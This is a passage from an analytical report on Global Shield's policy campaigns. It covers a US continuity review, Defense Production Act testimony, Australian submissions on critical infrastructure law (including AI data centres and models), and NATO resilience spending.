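The 2022 Act does not require such a review, so the mandate must come from somewhere else. The fifth section of the original Senate bill would have required the President to report on whether essential government functions could continue after a global catastrophe, whether the existing continuity directives needed revision, and how much adequate plans would cost. If Global Shield persuaded Congress to restore even part of this requirement, it filled a gap in the law that earlier advocates had tried and failed to prevent.

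But Founders Pledge doesn't name the statute, its section number, the agency responsible or the deadline. Congress can also ask for a review in the explanatory report that accompanies a bill. Agencies usually comply with such requests, but the requests are generally not binding and would not appear in the U.S. Code. Without a citation, readers can't tell how strong the mandate is or whether anyone has carried it out. Even with a citation, crediting Global Shield would require confirmation from someone in Congress, because the idea was already in a 2022 bill and other groups may have asked for it too.

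### Testimony on emergency production

Brown's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on 22 May 2025 is much better documented. It concerned the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue and subsidize the production of critical goods. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. It is a natural cause for an all-hazards group because a government would use the same powers in a war, a pandemic or an earthquake.

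Brown (2025), in *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, argued that officials put too much faith in these powers. Their plans often assume that if something runs short, the government will order more of it and industry will respond. However, an order for a thousand power transformers achieves little if no factory has the parts to make them. Brown asked Congress to renew the law and make four further changes:

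- simplify the agreements that let companies plan together for emergencies without breaking antitrust law
- revive a Cold War reserve of private-sector experts who trained to join the government in a crisis
- strengthen the interagency committee that oversees the law, which has failed to report regularly
- create a secure register of every use of the law's powers.

The last proposal responds to the large number of uses. Brown cited reports that the Defense Department invokes the priority power hundreds of thousands of times a year, far more than Congress can follow.

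Committees ignore much of what witnesses recommend, so the invitation shows access more than influence. Still, these proposals are specific enough that anyone can compare them with the text of a later renewal. Nobody can make that comparison for the continuity review until Founders Pledge or Global Shield names the law behind it.

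## The campaigns in Australia and at NATO

Global Shield's requests are easiest to check in Australia, which the Open Philanthropy grant listed, along with the United States, as a place to start. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the group's Australian arm made at least five written submissions to the Department of Home Affairs. Some proposed exact legal wording, which readers can compare with the rules the government later made. The NATO campaign is less well documented. Its clearest public statement is a 2026 commentary by Jobe Solomon, Global Shield's Director of NATO Policy, on how allies should count their spending on resilience.

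### Five submissions, mostly about one law

The Australian submissions mostly concern the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act). The Act requires companies that run essential services, such as electricity and water, to manage the risks to their own assets. It also lets the government give those companies orders in a crisis.

The submissions were well timed because the government was already revising the law. Jill Slay carried out an independent review between November 2025 and January 2026, and the government accepted all six recommendations in principle. Global Shield Australia contributed to that review and to consultations on new risk rules and ministerial powers. Its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026) describes the organisation as a member of the department's Resilience Expert Advisory Group. Membership of that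 group is better evidence of access than the submissions are, because anyone can respond to a public consultation.

### A national view of risk

Under the SOCI Act, a power company has to plan for problems at its own plants, but nobody has a legal duty to work out what would happen if the power, the phones and the ports all failed in the same week. In December 2025, Global Shield Australia proposed a clause to fill this gap. It would require the Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's top official, to assess the risks to the country's infrastructure at least every three years, including how failures could spread between sectors. The minister would then have to put the assessment, or a declassified version, before Parliament within 15 sitting days.

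The submission cites the American 2022 Act as a precedent, but its own clause improves on the Act, which requires an assessment only once every ten years and doesn't require a public version. Another model was Britain's National Risk Register, which rates 89 risks by likelihood and impact so that readers can compare them.

Global Shield Australia wanted the assessment to focus on systemic and catastrophic disruptions, but the draft clause covers every "material" hazard, with no mention of catastrophe. The department could comply with a report mostly about floods and ransomware.

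The government has not proposed such an assessment. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) sets out 21 possible reforms, none of which would require one. The closest would let the Secretary name published risk information that companies must consider in their plans. Global Shield Australia made a smaller request in August 2025 that may be more realistic. It asked the department's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre to add worst-case scenarios to the risk review it publishes every year, which would need no new law.

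The department has moved further on "systems of national significance", the assets it considers most important. Their operators' extra duties currently cover only cybersecurity. Global Shield Australia wanted the operators to plan for all hazards, including how long they could keep going without a key supplier. The department now proposes to replace cyber incident plans with broader resilience plans and to let vulnerability assessments cover all hazards, although the required exercises would still be about cybersecurity. Global Shield Australia was one of several parties calling for a broader approach, and Slay's review had also found the law too focused on cyber risk.

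### Emergency powers

The SOCI Act's "last resort" powers apply when a serious incident threatens Australia's stability, defence or national security. The Minister for Home Affairs can then demand information from companies or order them to act. In a serious cyber incident, the government can also send in the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, if the prime minister and defence minister agree.

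Global Shield Australia calls these powers untested. It asked the department to write down who would decide to use them and when, to publish guidance for companies, and to rehearse regularly with those companies. If a cyberattack hit banks and hospitals at once, financial and health regulators might each issue their own orders, and a bank could lose hours while its lawyers worked out which to follow.

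Banks, water companies and cybersecurity firms had also asked for clearer guidance, the water companies as early as 2020. If the department publishes a framework, it will be hard to say whose request led to it.

One of the May 2026 submissions addressed a separate power, which lets the minister give companies orders before a crisis begins. The power covers only threats to "security" as Australian intelligence law defines the word, such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. That leaves out solar storms, crop diseases, criminals who attack computers for money, and accidents like the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024. Global Shield Australia wanted the power to cover any serious threat to the country's stability, whatever the cause.

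The change follows from the all-hazards approach, but it would also give one minister much wider authority over private companies. One check on that authority is advice from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, which is poorly placed to advise on crop disease. Global Shield Australia acknowledges that ASIO's advice might not settle such cases and suggests revisiting the procedure "over time". It would be safer to decide who advises the minister before widening the power.

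### AI data centres and models

All five submissions raise AI, but none proposes a measure specific to pandemics or nuclear war. This emphasis matches the interests of Global Shield's largest donor, but it also reflects the Australian government's efforts to attract very large data centres.

The SOCI Act covers a data centre only if it wholly or primarily serves government bodies or other critical infrastructure and handles data critical to their business. Global Shield Australia gives the example of a Sydney data centre that trains and hosts an AI model. The model might later help run power grids and hospitals, but the centre could still fall outside the law because it also serves small businesses and consumers. Global Shield Australia wanted the law to cover centres that train or host advanced models, whoever their customers are.

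The government's 2026 proposals would do something similar by replacing the customer test and covering significant data centres directly. The Department of Home Affairs gives a different reason, which is that it wants operators to be able to tell for themselves whether the law applies to them. The proposals were not yet law when the department invited comments by 31 July 2026, and its *Proposed amendments to streamline and modernise the SOCI Act 2018* lists that consultation as closed.

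Global Shield Australia also wants the law to cover AI models themselves once the country depends on them as it does on telecommunications. Ordinary software often crashes when it fails, so people notice, but a faulty model might give slightly wrong answers for hours or days. A data centre's operator could keep the building secure and the servers running without noticing the fault. None of the 21 proposed reforms names AI models as a class of critical asset.

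### One changed phrase

The closest match between a request and a final text is in the rules for risk management programs, the plans that companies must keep under the SOCI Act. A government draft, *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (Department of Home Affairs, 2026), listed new risks that companies would have to minimize or eliminate. One was described only as the "deployment of advanced, novel and emerging technology".

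Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026) pointed out that this wording made modernization sound like a danger, although the same list told companies to replace outdated systems. It proposed new wording on 1 May. The final rules took effect on 10 June, and the law firm Corrs' summary, *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, gives the revised version.

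| Version | What the company does with the technology | Harm the company must guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Government draft, March 2026 | Deploys it | Not specified |
| Global Shield Australia's proposal, May 2026 | Develops, deploys or hosts it | Harm to Australia's stability, security or defence |
| Final rules, June 2026 | Deploys or hosts it | Harm to the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality |

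The government added hosting and a test of harm, both of which Global Shield Australia had requested. It left out development, and its test concerns harm to the asset, not to the country. Corrs doesn't say who prompted the changes. Other companies or officials could have noticed the same drafting problem, so Global Shield Australia's influence is plausible but unproven.

The reference to "hosting" also covers less than Global Shield Australia hoped. The new rules apply to nine kinds of asset, which do not include data centres, according to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*. Global Shield Australia had asked for their inclusion in February, in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026), and asked again in May. An electricity company that hosts an AI model on its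 own servers must therefore deal with the new risk by June 2027, but these rules do not require the same of a commercial data centre that hosts the model for thousands of customers. The older, weaker rules may still apply to the data centre.

### NATO's resilience pledge

Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges NATO members to maintain their ability to withstand attack and disruption. The duty now extends well beyond armies. In RUSI's *From Tehran to Brussels*, Solomon says it includes critical infrastructure, civil defence, energy security and continuity of government. In 2016 the allies agreed seven baseline requirements for civilian resilience. Armies depend on that resilience too, because commercial companies own and operate about 90% of major military transport services and 95% of transatlantic undersea fibre-optic networks.

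At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO allies promised to raise defence-related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5% is for core military needs and up to 1.5% is for related items. RUSI's *NATO’s High-Stakes Summit* lists cyber defence, resilience, and better roads, railways and bridges for moving troops among them.

NATO gave no guidance on what counts beyond such general categories, according to an Atlantic Council analysis that Solomon cites. Some allies have exploited loose definitions before, counting border security, military pensions and unrelated budget lines towards NATO's 2014 target of spending 2% of GDP on defence.

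The same thing could happen with Sweden. It has given Ukraine more than $10.6 billion in military aid, and the Hague declaration lets allies count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence. Sweden's defence minister has indicated that the government may put this aid in the 1.5% category. Solomon thinks it could go under the 3.5% for core defence instead. Other governments may copy Sweden's accounting because it is one of the alliance's leading examples of civil defence.

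A hypothetical country with a GDP of $600 billion would need to spend $9 billion a year to reach 1.5%. If it counted $4 billion of weapons for Ukraine, only $5 billion would have to go to everything else in the category. The weapons might greatly improve European security, but they wouldn't keep the country's own hospitals running in a blackout.

### Solomon's three proposals

Solomon first wants NATO to publish rules on what qualifies. The rules should be public because the companies that own cables, ports and power lines will have to do much of the work, and they need to know the definition to plan for it.

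The second proposal is to reserve part of existing investment and innovation programmes for projects that count towards the 1.5%, with incentives for private investors. Solomon names the NATO Innovation Fund and the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic among these programmes. Upgraded railways and power grids are promising candidates because they can earn money in peacetime and help in a crisis. Emergency grain and spare hospital beds earn little until there is a disaster, so governments would probably have to pay for those themselves.

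Third, Solomon proposes guidance to steer national spending towards the seven baseline requirements. The guidance would be modelled on the capability targets NATO already sets for military forces. Where possible, it would also match the European Union's planned preparedness standards, so that countries in both organizations don't do the work twice. This is the most important of the three proposals, because rules on what qualifies would stop a government from counting pensions but not from spending everything on bridges and neglecting its water supply.

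The main obstacle is political, because NATO decides by consensus and the governments that benefit from vague rules would have to agree to stricter ones. A government struggling to reach 5% has an obvious reason to keep the rules vague. Solomon hoped the allies would clarify the pledge at their Ankara summit in July 2026. The RUSI commentary gives his personal views as the campaign's director and predates the summit, so it is not evidence of any change in NATO policy.

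### Would wartime resilience help in other catastrophes?

Solomon argues that work on the seven requirements would also protect allies against other shocks. The commentary's main example is the recent conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, raised fuel prices across Europe and disrupted fertilizer supplies. A country with several suppliers and a sturdier grid would cope better with such disruptions and with many smaller emergencies.

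The benefit is less certain in a global catastrophe. If war closes one shipping route, an importer can buy fertilizer or grain elsewhere. After a large nuclear war, harvests could fail in many exporting countries at once, and having more suppliers would help little. A plan for conventional war might also leave out the food reserves that allies would need after a nuclear one. Resilience might make nuclear war slightly less likely if it convinced an enemy that an attack would fail, but this deterrent effect would be hard to test.

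Backup power and a working government would help as much in a pandemic as in a war. Strengthening a railway bridge to carry tanks would hardly help in a pandemic, and military planning gives no particular reason to fund vaccine research or watch for new diseases. A government could therefore meet the 1.5% target and still be badly prepared for a pandemic.

Solomon mentions AI mainly as a technology that makes it easier for small groups to cause catastrophic harm. Better-defended networks would limit some of that harm, especially from cyberattacks. But none of the three proposals would affect how companies build AI models or whom they let use them. The Australian campaign at least asks for duties on the companies that train and host the models.
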